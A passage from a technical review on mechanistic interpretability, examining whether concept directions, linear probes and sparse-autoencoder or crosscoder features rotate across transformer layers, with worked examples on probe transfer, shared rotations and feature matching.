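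The main experiment used 128 sentences and Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek and English model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers repeated it with 1,024 sentences, and also tested an instruction-tuned version of Krikri and a related model adapted to Greek financial texts.

At every layer, a logistic-regression probe predicted the word order from four numbers per sentence: the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how heavy the extremes are) of the activations at all the tokens after the word that opens the relative clause. In a control test that used the tokens up to and including that word, where the two versions don't yet differ, accuracy stayed at chance.

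Native AUROC peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. Probes from about layers 5 to 19 worked on one another's data. The researchers also trained a single probe on the combined data from layers 20 to 31 and tested it on each earlier layer. Its AUROC was significantly below 0.5 across a run of early layers. Most of the probe coefficients changed sign around layer 22. Both larger-sample comparisons with the related models showed the same general pattern.

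Zacharopoulos and colleagues interpret these results as a shift towards the canonical form in the late layers. There are several problems with this interpretation.

#### Four statistics are not a concept direction

The probe was not trained on the activation vectors, so a change in the sign of its coefficients is not a rotation of a concept direction. Suppose an activation is b + c for canonical sentences and b − c for the others, where b is the shared part. Let c be (0, 1) at both layers, so that the concept direction doesn't move. If b is (3, 1) at the earlier layer, the squared length is 13 for canonical sentences and 9 for the others. If b is (3, −1) at the later layer, these values swap. A probe trained on the size of the activations would reverse its sign, although only the shared part has changed.

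A layer could also turn the concept direction by 90 degrees without changing the four statistics. It could do this by rearranging the coordinates of every activation in the same way, because the statistics don't depend on which coordinate holds which value.

#### A shifted threshold explains the labels

On the run of early layers, the late probe classified 98.0% of the canonical sentences and 99.3% of the non-canonical ones as canonical, so its accuracy was 49.3%. Zacharopoulos and colleagues present the 99.3% figure as evidence of a systematic shift towards the canonical form, but the probe gave nearly every sentence that label.

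A misplaced threshold would produce this result. The four statistics probably have different typical values in early and late layers, partly because activations grow with depth. If so, a threshold fitted to late layers could put almost every sentence on the same side when applied to early layers. The researchers rescaled the statistics by their median and spread, but that removes the difference only if they rescaled each layer separately.

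#### What the below-chance AUROC adds

An offset cannot push the AUROC below 0.5, so the late probe tended to score non-canonical sentences as more canonical than canonical ones. A negative cosine between the probe's direction and the class-mean difference in the new data would explain this reversal, as with the square-circle probe in *How are linear representations learned?*, though here both vectors lie in the space of the four statistics.

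The below-chance AUROC is therefore evidence that the relationship between these statistics and word order reversed, which the labels alone could not show.

The below-chance scores could still be due to chance, because word order was barely readable in the late layers and a probe trained on such a weak signal can end up with the wrong sign. Such a probe would rank sentences wrongly at many early layers, because those layers represent word order in a similar way. The run of below-chance scores is therefore closer to one observation than to many. Repeating the test with 1,024 sentences makes chance less likely, but the sentences came from the same templates and the three models are closely related.

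If late layers made non-canonical sentences look canonical, a probe from the middle layers should classify late activations of those sentences as canonical. The main test instead applied a late probe to early activations. In tests across the whole network, transfer involving the final layers approached chance, which fits a loss of readable information at least as well as a recoding. To look for a jump, one could fit probes on the full activation vectors and plot the cosine between probe directions in adjacent layers around layer 22.

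### Different features at different depths

A probe's direction can also change because the label is readable from one feature in early layers and from another in later ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give a clear example in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. At every layer of four models, they trained logistic-regression probes on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them at the same layer on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

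In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on ordinary statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds of statement well.

Poulis and colleagues explain this with two features. One represents truth regardless of how the statement is worded. The other, which they call the polarity-dependent direction, points one way for true affirmative statements and the opposite way for true negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two features, because they always match on those statements.

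To see what happens to the probe, put the polarity-dependent feature on the first axis with strength a, and general truth on the second axis with strength b. The true-minus-false difference is then proportional to (a, b) for affirmative statements and (−a, b) for negated ones. The cosine between the two directions is

(b² − a²) / (a² + b²).

The cosine similarity between the measured directions is −1 when only the polarity-dependent feature is present, 0 when the two features are equally strong, and 1 when only general truth is present. Marks and Tegmark saw these same three stages in LLaMA-2-13B. The measured directions could have turned because the relative strength of the two underlying features changed, while the features' own directions stayed fixed.

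Poulis and colleagues also estimated how much of the truth-related variance each feature explained. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent feature explained about 38% and general truth about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 general truth explained more. If the two axes are fixed and perpendicular, and these shares stand for a² and b², the affirmative direction is 27 degrees from the polarity-dependent axis at layer 7 and 45 degrees from it at layer 12. The angle would reach 90 degrees once the polarity-dependent feature is gone. The direction would therefore turn by 63 degrees after layer 7, but by an average of less than 4 degrees per layer between layers 7 and 12.

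Even a gradual change like this can make transfer scores switch abruptly. Suppose that the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions rises evenly over five layers, and that the classes are very well separated. Let s, the gap between the average scores in standard deviations, be 10 times the cosine:

| Layer | Cosine | s | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −6 | 0.00 |
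| 2 | −0.3 | −3 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 6 | 1.00 |

The cosine changes by the same amount at each step, but almost all of the change in AUROC happens between layers 2 and 4. This is because AUROC hardly changes near 0 or 1, which can also produce sharp blocks in transfer matrices.

The cosines between the probes' weights also changed sharply in the middle layers. Early probes pointed in different directions from late ones, and late probes resembled one another more. Logistic regression may have exaggerated the change, because it gives more weight to less noisy features and can shift weight from one feature to another faster than the features' strengths change.

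The pattern was weaker for arithmetic and for statements that required counting cities. These labels became readable later and often less reliably. At layer 12, a probe for one-step sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65. Noisier directions may therefore partly explain the weaker pattern. These results also show that the depth of a transition can depend on the task, even within one model.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect within a single layer. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions under the two prompts were almost perpendicular in some layers. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, but leaving out "Answer" restored most of the similarity. Adding "Answer:" had moved the probe to a different point in the text, where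 the model was about to respond. A profile across layers is therefore meaningful only if the prompt and the token position stay the same.

Researchers can test whether the probe has switched to a different feature by training it on an equal mix of affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-dependent feature then cancels out in the difference in means, leaving the general truth feature. If the direction still changes sharply at the same layer, a switch between these two features is not the cause.

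## Does the concept move, or does the whole activation space move?

Much of the rotation of concept directions is shared by the whole activation space. In two studies, a single rotation fitted without using a given concept accounted for roughly 50% to 70% of that concept's movement between adjacent layers. The rest is harder to interpret because it mixes changes specific to the concept with stretching of the space and estimation noise.

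### Three explanations of a low cosine

Henry found an average cosine of 0.285 between a concept's directions at the two ends of a segment. A value that low has at least three possible explanations. The model may re-encode the concept along a new direction while other concepts stay where they are. The layers may instead apply a shared map, a single transformation of the whole space that carries every concept along. Or the change may come from accumulation, in which the concept's old component persists while later layers add new ones that change the direction of the total.

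| Test | Re-encoding | Shared map | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from random texts | Turn less than the concept | Turn about as much | Depends on what the layers add |
| Similarities between concepts | Change | Stay the same if the map is a rotation | Stay the same only if the additions have the same pattern of similarities |
| Map fitted on other concepts | Fails | Works | Works if the additions are a linear function of the existing activation |
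| Component along the old direction | Shrinks or disappears | Shrinks under a pure rotation | Keeps its length |

The same update can be both a shared map and accumulation. Suppose a layer adds Ax to every activation x, where A is a fixed matrix. The new activation is (I + A)x, where I is the identity matrix, so the layer adds to the running sum and also applies one linear map to all concepts. If Ax is always perpendicular to x and half as long, every direction turns by about 27 degrees and every vector grows by about 12%. Comparing directions before and after the layer would therefore show a rotation, even though the original component x is still there at full length.

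The two descriptions no longer agree if a second layer repeats the turn in the same plane, because that layer cancels part of the old component and reduces it to 0.75 of its original length.

### How a layer moves directions and probes

A layer is not a linear function, but near typical activations we can approximate it by

x′ ≈ Mx + b,

where M is a matrix and b a constant vector. The constant cancels when we subtract one class mean from the other, so a difference of means d becomes

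d′ = Md.

Probe weights follow a different rule. For the probe to give the same scores at the next layer, its new weights w′ must satisfy w′ᵀMx = wᵀx for every x. (The constant b only shifts the threshold.) If M has an inverse, the solution is

w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw,

the inverse transpose of M times w. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use the same rule for vectors that measure how strongly an activation promotes each word in the vocabulary. They point out that the angles between such vectors survive only if M is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform growth. In that case the inverse transpose equals M up to a scale factor, so probe weights and mean differences turn together.

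If M stretches the space unevenly, the mean difference d and the weights w turn differently. Let both d and w be (1, 1), and let M multiply the second coordinate by 4. The mean difference becomes (1, 4) and the weights become (1, 0.25). They turn 31 degrees in opposite directions, so they end up 62 degrees apart. The gap between the average scores is still 2, because the changes cancel in the dot product. The direction (1, 0) does not turn.

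The same rule applies to a probe refitted at the next layer. The best linear weights given earlier, w = S⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), become exactly (M⁻¹)ᵀw when M transforms both the means and the covariance matrix. A shared map alone can therefore rotate the regression weights and the difference between class means by different angles.

### Separating rotation from stretch

Any square matrix can be split into a stretch followed by a rotation:

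M = QS.

In the polar decomposition M = QS, the symmetric matrix S stretches or shrinks the space along perpendicular axes, and Q rotates it, possibly with a reflection. The singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ holds the stretch factors, gives Q = UVᵀ and S = VΣVᵀ.

Researchers who have examples from both layers can also look for the best rotation directly, a method called orthogonal Procrustes. Put the centred vectors from one layer into the rows of a matrix X and the matching vectors from the other layer into the rows of Y. The task is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

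‖XR − Y‖²,

the total squared distance between the rotated vectors and their targets. A rotation doesn't change the lengths of the rows, so this is equivalent to maximising the total dot product between each rotated row and its target. The solution again comes from a singular value decomposition: if XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

A good fit on the vectors used to find the rotation R proves little when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. A rotation can map any two perpendicular directions onto any other perpendicular pair, even if the pairs are unrelated. A more useful test is to check whether R also works for concepts left out of the fit.

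A measured rotation between layers reflects more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating the coordinates leaves the model's behaviour unchanged only if the same rotation is applied to the token embeddings, every layer and the output step. Such a rotation would turn the directions at layers 10 and 11 equally, so the angle between them would not change.

### Random texts turn as fast as concepts

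The adjacent-layer cosines for mathematical concepts are 0.88 to 0.90, and Gangloff got the same values from 20 pseudo-concepts. This match would be surprising if only the mathematical concepts moved. Each pseudo-concept was the mean activation on 90 texts drawn at random from the texts about all the concepts, minus the overall average. The pseudo-concepts also lost their original direction over the same 10 to 11 layers.

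A pseudo-concept is mostly ordinary variation between texts. The split-half cosine of 0.70 implies that, in squared length, the part of an activation specific to the individual text is about 8 to 19 times as large as the part due to its concept, depending on how many texts the concept has. About 90% of a typical pseudo-concept is therefore unrelated to any of the 201 concepts. Concept directions turned no faster than this unrelated variation, so re-encoding one concept at a time can't be the main reason they turn.

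The pseudo-concepts also help with the problem of shared noise. They are essentially sampling error, so their adjacent-layer cosine estimates k, the cosine between the errors at two layers. If k and the observed cosine for concepts are both 0.89, the formula for shared texts gives a true cosine of 0.89 as well, so using the same texts at every layer probably didn't distort this figure.

#### Similarities between concepts

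Gangloff also computed the similarity between every pair of concepts at each layer. From about a quarter of the depth to the second-to-last layer, the similarities at different layers correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. If "ring" and "field" are close at one layer, they tend to be close at another, even though both directions have turned.

A shared rotation would give a correlation of exactly 1, but the high correlation doesn't prove that a shared rotation exists. The similarities could also come from the texts' vocabulary. Related structures tend to appear in texts with similar words, and word statistics alone accounted for the way Gangloff's concept vectors reflect the distance between structures. Any two layers that retain enough information about vocabulary could therefore have similar tables, even without a simple map between them.

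#### A map tested on other concepts

A stronger test is to predict where a concept will go. Gangloff fitted a map between two layers on 75% of the concepts, requiring it to act as a rotation on the space that the concept vectors span, and applied it to the remaining 25%. Across the four models, the cosines between predicted and actual vectors were much higher than those without a map:

| Distance between layers | Cosine without a map | Cosine with the map |
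|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.87–0.96 (30–16°) | 0.94–0.98 (20–11°) |
| Four layers | 0.58–0.79 (55–38°) | 0.79–0.91 (38–24°) |

The squared length of a unit vector's component perpendicular to the predicted direction is 1 − cos². If the ends of each range come from the same models, the map removes 43 to 54% of this at both distances. About half of the movement is therefore a rotation common to many concepts.

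Gangloff warns that shared sampling noise may inflate both the similarity results and the map results. A map that carries text content in general will also carry the sampling errors of a held-out concept, so the prediction will look better than it would for the concept alone. This weakens conclusions about concepts more than conclusions about the whole space, because the shared-map explanation predicts that ordinary text content moves under the same map.

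Using separate halves of the texts at the two layers, as described earlier, would remove this effect. Testing the fitted map on the pseudo-concepts would also help. If it predicted them just as well, that would show the map applies far beyond mathematics.

### A rotation fitted without any concepts

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine copies of a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, with a width of 768 and 125 million parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, and five trained successfully. Oskin fitted a rotation between adjacent layers on about 250,000 token activations, without using concepts, then applied it to the model's concept directions.

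The rotation predicted the concept directions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming they had not moved. The directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer, which matches the R² of 0.76 if we treat R² as a squared cosine. By the same conversion, an R² of 0.93 leaves 15 degrees between the predicted and actual directions. The rotation therefore explains about 71% of the movement, which is more than in Gangloff's models, and the remaining angle is in the same range as theirs.

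A single rotation for each pair of layers also kept 98 to 99% of its agreement on different inputs, so the rotation depends little on the text. Noise can make a fitted rotation look large in a high-dimensional space, but a uniform rotation of 29 degrees is well below what noise would produce. In the matrix distance Oskin uses, it is 13.9 from no rotation, while two unrelated rotations are about 39 apart.

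#### Why the space turns

Oskin explains the turn by approximating what a layer adds to an activation x as Ax, which makes the whole layer I + A. Oskin then takes the rotation Q from the polar decomposition of I + A. Any A is the sum of a symmetric matrix and an antisymmetric one. The antisymmetric part always adds a vector perpendicular to x, as in the 27-degree example above. If A were purely symmetric and not large enough to reverse any direction, I + A would be a pure stretch, which could still turn individual directions but would have no rotation common to all of them.

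Nothing in the transformer architecture requires A to be symmetric, because each layer uses separate weights to read from the residual stream and write to it. In a large random matrix, the symmetric and antisymmetric parts each have about 0.71 of the matrix's length. In Oskin's models, the antisymmetric part had 0.675 to 0.687 of the length. The layers are therefore almost as asymmetric as random matrices, which suggests that the turn may be a by-product of the architecture with no function of its own.

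The result of an intervention fits this explanation. In some training runs, Oskin inserted a fixed 90-degree rotation halfway through the network and added a training objective that specified when the model should form its prediction. The rotation changed the coordinates used in the first half, but the concept directions there still turned by 28.7 degrees per layer, compared with 29.0 in ordinary models.

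#### Whole activations do more than rotate

A rotation describes the changes in full activations much less well. From layer 8 to layer 11, the best-fitting rotation captured only 38% of the change, and activations grew to 1.74 times their earlier length. From layer 1 to layer 6, the best fit captured 33%, and activations grew to 1.59 times their earlier length. A rotation can't change a vector's length, so the layers must also be adding content that makes the activations larger.

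Oskin concludes that the last few layers add the final answer as a new component, rather than turning earlier content towards the output. Concept directions can still keep much of their arrangement, because the rotation of concepts and the growth of whole activations are different quantities.

### Following one direction through the network

A later study used the same 12-layer architecture to ask what happens to a direction after someone writes it into the residual stream. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added a test direction to the activations at 10% of token positions and ran the model with and without it. Subtracting the two runs gives the change that the addition caused at every later layer. For a direction added before layer 3, the cosine between this change and the original direction fell as follows:

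| Layers later | Measured cosine | Cosine if each layer multiplied it by 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

A cosine of 0.89 is an angle of 27 degrees, close to the 29 degrees per layer for concepts in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* and within the range that Gangloff measured in larger models. Over three layers, the cosine also falls as we would expect if each layer rotated the change into new dimensions. Over nine layers, it falls somewhat faster than that.

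Oskin then tested whether rotation explains this decline. The rotations fitted to the activations themselves were 10 to 18 degrees per layer, except for 81 degrees at the first step. After three layers, the measured change in the model was closer to the original direction (cosine 0.70) than to the direction carried through the fitted rotations (cosine 0.60).

Even the 0.60 is weak evidence for the rotation, because the original and rotated directions are similar. If they are 37 degrees apart, for example, any change with a cosine of 0.70 to the original direction should have a cosine of about 0.56 to the rotated direction. When Oskin removed this overlap, the rotation added only 0.065 to 0.11. Most of what accumulated over the layers was the model's response to the addition, and none of the fitted maps predicted its direction.

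#### Does the added component survive?

Oskin argues that a vector someone adds to the residual stream stays there in the same coordinates, because each layer only adds to the sum. The falling cosine is compatible with this. If the original component keeps a length of 1 while the cosine falls to 0.25, the length of the total change must have grown to 4.

But the cosine would also be 0.25 if later layers had cancelled half of the component and the total change had a length of only 2. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers often cancel part of each other's additions, so this is worth checking. The dot product of the change and the original direction would show how much of the component remains, as long as it isn't divided by the length of the change.

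### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies' main results are compatible because they measure different things. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* estimates the concept directions separately at each layer, so each estimate includes anything related to the concept that the layer has added. *Through the Looking Glass* tracks the effects of one artificial change. Under accumulation, the estimated direction rotates while the original component stays fixed.

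The two experiments also involve different matrices. The mean Jacobian, which is a layer's average local slope, predicts the effect of a small change to an activation. The other matrix is the best linear predictor of the layer's output from its input, fitted over many texts. The two would be identical if activations followed a multivariate Gaussian distribution. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* reports a cosine similarity of only 0.44 between them on real activations, compared with 0.98 on synthetic Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. A rotation fitted to ordinary activations can therefore poorly predict the effect of adding a direction by hand.

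The result also depends on which direction is added. The model's activations effectively use about 175 of the 768 dimensions in the middle layers, so less than half of a random direction's length lies in the space the model normally uses. Oskin compared four kinds of direction and found that random ones were preserved best at every depth. The main directions along which activations normally vary changed the most at seven of the eight depths tested. Naturally occurring concepts may therefore change more than an arbitrary test direction does.

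The concept directions turned by 29 degrees per layer, while the rotations fitted to activations in the later study turned by only 10 to 18 degrees, and this difference remains unexplained. A rotation in 768 dimensions consists of many turns in separate planes, and the 10 to 18 degrees is the median over those planes. Concepts may lie mostly in planes that turn more. In the later study, tables of average activations for individual tokens turned by 56 degrees per layer, so the angle depends on which vectors one compares.

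#### How much a shared map explains

*Through the Looking Glass* also fitted an unrestricted linear map between adjacent layers and tested it on new token positions. This map accounted for 74% of what a typical layer adds, and a rotation alone accounted for 63%. These percentages are ratios of lengths. As shares of squared length, they are 55% and 40%. The rotation figure of 40% is close to the 33 to 38% in the earlier study, although that study measured changes over several layers.

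The difference between the two maps, which shows how much a shared stretch contributes, was 11 percentage points at a typical layer and 35 at the first. Replacing one layer's output at a single position with the map's prediction left the model's top next token unchanged in a median of 92% of cases. Linear maps can therefore approximate much of what a layer ordinarily does.

The 74% may be too high for concept directions, though. Activations contain a few large coordinates that hardly vary between inputs, and a linear map can use them to add almost the same vector to every activation. The added vector would count towards the 74% but would cancel in a difference of class means. Fitting the map to centred activations would remove this effect.

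Murphy and Brostow made a similar comparison between language models rather than layers. They used fitted maps to carry steering vectors from one model to another and measured how closely the transferred vectors' side effects on other words matched those of the receiving model's own vector. Rotations recovered 92% of the agreement that unrestricted linear maps achieved. Rescaling the axes according to each model's covariance closed most of the remaining gap. A similar correction between layers might improve Gangloff's predictions, which allowed only a rotation.

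Both of Oskin's studies rely mainly on one small architecture, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Some evidence from larger models comes from *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), which computed layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. According to Oskin, the results show that rotation dominates in early layers, while late layers are closer to symmetric. If so, probe weights and class means should turn together less closely in late layers, where more of the change would be a stretch.

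### What remains specific to a concept

A shared rotation can't change the angle between two concept directions, so it can't explain what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. Across layers, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements went from opposed to perpendicular to aligned.

A shared stretch could explain part of this. In the model with two underlying features, the affirmative direction is (a, b) and the negated one is (−a, b), where b is the strength of general truth. Stretching the second axis brings the two directions closer together. But if b is zero at an early layer, the directions are exact opposites, and every linear map keeps them that way. A later layer would then have to create the general truth feature by a non-linear computation or bring it in from another token.

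No map of this kind can account for information that comes from other tokens. The concepts Gangloff studied were unreadable from the last token's input vector but partly readable after one layer. No linear map of that vector could have produced this change, because the vector didn't contain the information. A shared map can carry a concept only after attention has brought it to that position, which may be why directions change less regularly in early layers.

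Gangloff's map leaves half of the movement unexplained. Re-encoding of the concept accounts for at most that half, unless shared noise has made the map look better than it is. Some of the half may instead come from a stretch shared by the whole space, or from noise that differs between layers. To measure the concept's part, one could fit an unrestricted map on random texts, apply it to the concept's direction, and compare the remaining error with the error for held-out random-text directions. Only a larger error for the concept would show that the model treats it differently from other content.

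The same comparison would help interpret the risk-taking directions, which seem to turn by about 45 degrees per layer. If random directions from the same prompts turned by only 27 degrees, that would be good evidence that the model re-encodes its disposition towards risk from layer to layer.

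## Do features found without labels keep their direction across layers?

Features learned without labels also change direction from layer to layer, but the published evidence is mostly qualitative and includes few angles to compare with those for labelled concepts. It is still a useful check on probe results, because a probe's direction depends on the labels and texts researchers chose. For instance, a truth probe trained only on affirmative statements can mix two features, and its direction can then seem to rotate across layers when their relative strength changes.

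### Three ways to follow a feature

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from activations alone. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n d_n.

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is the feature's strength on this token. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has entries, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. An encoder computes the strengths from the activation, and a decoder holds the directions. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is strongest to find out what it detects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats the learned directions only as candidate estimates of the features that the model uses.

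An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers a single layer. Researchers have extended the method to several layers in three ways:

| Method | What makes it the same feature at two layers | Directions per feature | Can it show rotation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match separate dictionaries | Similar directions, or strength on the same tokens | One per layer | Yes, but matching by direction biases the result |
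| Train one dictionary on all layers | The same direction | One | No |
| Train a crosscoder | One strength shared by all layers | One per layer | Yes |

A single dictionary cannot show rotation because each entry has one fixed direction. If a feature turns, the dictionary needs several entries to represent it. For example, if a feature turns into a new dimension at every layer, with a cosine of 0.89 between adjacent layers, its original direction accounts for half of its squared length after three layers and a quarter after six. If the dictionary also has an entry for the feature's direction six layers later, both entries fit the feature equally well halfway between those layers. One entry would then seem to disappear and another to appear, although the model has a single feature that turned gradually.

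### Matching separate dictionaries

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched features by when they were active. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, using existing dictionaries with 24,576 features at each of 12 layers, and computed the correlation between the activation strengths of every pair of features at adjacent layers. They counted a feature as passed on if its correlation with some feature at the next layer was at least 0.95.

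Some features persisted across many layers. One that detected words such as "panic" had a close counterpart at every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But more than half of the features at each layer had no such counterpart, and the share rose to 80% in later layers.

These figures don't measure rotation, because correlation compares how strongly features activate and ignores their directions. A feature could turn by 90 degrees and still have a correlation of 1 with its counterpart. A feature can also lose its match without turning, if the next dictionary splits it into several narrower ones. Balcells and colleagues found a feature for the word "special" in many contexts at layer 5, and a related one at layer 7 that focused on the titles of law enforcement officials. They also tried comparing directions, but dropped the method after unpromising early results, partly because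 the residual stream's organisation might change with depth.

Some of the missing matches may come from differences between training runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared the directions in dictionaries trained on the same data with different random seeds. With 512 features, 91.8% had a match in the retrained dictionary, but with 32,768 features, 54.5% did. The data and the matching rule differ from those of Balcells and colleagues, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. A dictionary retrained at the same layer would give the right baseline, just as split-half reliability does for a concept direction.

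#### Matching by direction

Other studies match features by comparing the dictionaries' weights, which requires no text. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features one to one between layers of Gemma 2 2B, choosing the pairing with the most similar weights overall. A language model then judged whether short descriptions of the paired features meant the same thing. For features starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity in meaning declined gradually but remained for about five layers.

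Before layer 10, almost no matched pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionaries, rather than to features changing quickly in early layers, as labelled concepts seem to do. The average number of active features per token jumped between 59 and 141 in the first few layers. When they chose dictionaries with more similar averages, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better.

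Matching by direction has a more basic limitation for measuring rotation, because it favours features that have turned little. If a feature had a cosine of 0.89 between each pair of adjacent layers and kept turning into new dimensions, its cosine with its original direction would fall below 0.7 after four layers. A study with that cutoff would count the feature as lost, and the remaining features would look more stable than the full set. Matching features by their activation strengths first and then measuring the angle would avoid this bias.

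Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, compared features only between neighbouring layers and joined the matches into chains. A chain can follow a feature as its direction changes, but one wrong match can lead it to a different feature. They found that features with similar directions tended to be active on the same tokens. Removing a feature's closest match from the previous layer switched the feature off more often than removing one chosen at random from its five closest matches.

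The most stable directions may belong mainly to simple features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features at layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2. When two features had very similar directions, their descriptions had an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for pairs with dissimilar directions. But the pairs with similar directions were overwhelmingly features for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Matt". The model has this information before its first layer, so the residual stream only has to carry it forward. The model has to compute more abstract concepts across layers, and their directions may rotate more.

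#### What a low cosine means

Two features at neighbouring layers can be closely linked even if their directions are very different. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of two features that lead to a third. The first is in the residual stream after layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the second is in the output of layer 8's multilayer perceptron, and the third is in the residual stream after layer 8. They found 38,125 combinations in which removing the second feature changed the third by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of these, neither of the first two had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the third. The figure was 54% in Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations.

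This shows that matching features by direction misses many causal links, but it doesn't show that features rotate. The third feature may be a new one that layer 8 computes from the other two, and a new feature need not point in the same direction as the features it is computed from. A low cosine between linked features is therefore evidence of rotation only if they represent the same thing.

### One dictionary for every layer

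*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* trained a single dictionary on activations from all layers of a model, mainly using Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For any one token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and this layer differed between tokens. The researchers had expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones, because the residual stream carries information forward.

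To quantify this, they computed the variance of the layer numbers at which each feature was active. Over 10 million tokens, a typical feature's variance was 54 to 88% of the total for all features, depending on the model. For a single token, it was only about 1 to 10% of the same feature's variance over all tokens. In a 12-layer model whose features, taken together, are active equally often at every layer, shares of 70% and 5% would give a standard deviation of about 2.9 layers over all tokens but only 0.6 layers for a single token.

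The researchers see drift in the model's representations as a likely obstacle. If a feature's direction changes from layer to layer, a fixed dictionary entry would match it for only a few layers. But if the direction depended only on depth, those layers would be the same for every token, and the large variance over all tokens suggests they are not. The model may instead compute the same information at different depths for different tokens.

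A feature can also become inactive without changing direction. The dictionary allowed only 32 active features per activation, and the researchers rescaled the activations to a standard size at every layer. If the residual stream grows eightfold while one component keeps its length, rescaling shrinks that component to an eighth of its earlier size. Other features can then displace it from the top 32, even though it remains unchanged in the stream.

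#### Did alignment help?

If drift were the main problem, aligning the layers first should make features stay active across more of them. The researchers aligned the layers by passing each one's activations through its tuned lens. The variance over all tokens fell to 37–41% of the total, so features became more closely tied to particular depths. The single-token ratio rose, and in plots features stayed active at slightly more layers, but the researchers judged the results to be much the same overall.

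The higher ratio is not good evidence that features lasted longer, because its denominator, the variance over all tokens, had fallen. If that variance drops from 70% to 39% of an unchanged total, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.8 even if no feature lasts longer. The small overall effect doesn't rule out rotation either, because a tuned lens doesn't necessarily align the directions of individual features. A map fitted directly between the activations of two layers would be a better test.

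### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets a feature change direction. It calculates a single set of strengths from the activations of several layers together, and uses these strengths to reconstruct each layer:

x(l) ≈ b(l) + z₁d₁(l) + z₂d₂(l) + … + z_n d_n(l).

Each feature has the same strength at every layer, but a separate direction dᵢ(l) at each layer l. For example, the angle between dᵢ(10) and dᵢ(11) measures how far feature i turns from layer 10 to layer 11.

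Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic. They trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. Most features had their longest direction vector at one particular layer, but many had substantial vectors at most or all layers. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder achieved a lower loss than 18 separate sparse autoencoders, which suggests that the layers share a lot of information.

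Most features' directions were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even where the vectors remained long. Some features kept a fairly stable direction, while others lasted through the whole model but changed direction quickly. The note shows this with 36 randomly chosen features and gives no average angle. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two directions can be much more similar than chance and still be far apart.

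Another experiment in the note suggests how features drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before a multilayer perceptron and on the output the perceptron added to it. For features present in both, the two directions had only a weak positive relation on average. The perceptron seems to output many features in a different direction, which fits the accumulation described in the previous section.

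#### Most crosscoder features depend on one or two layers

A long direction vector at a layer doesn't mean that the crosscoder uses that layer to detect the feature. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of each model. They then replaced one layer's activation with zeros, left the others unchanged, and measured the average relative change in each feature's strength. If S(l) is the change for layer l, the feature's functional coherence is

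[S(1) + S(2) + … + S(8)] / (largest S).

The result is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. A value of 2 can mean two equally important layers, or one layer with an effect of 0.7 and seven with effects of 0.1 each. Norm coherence is the same ratio calculated from the lengths of the feature's direction vectors.

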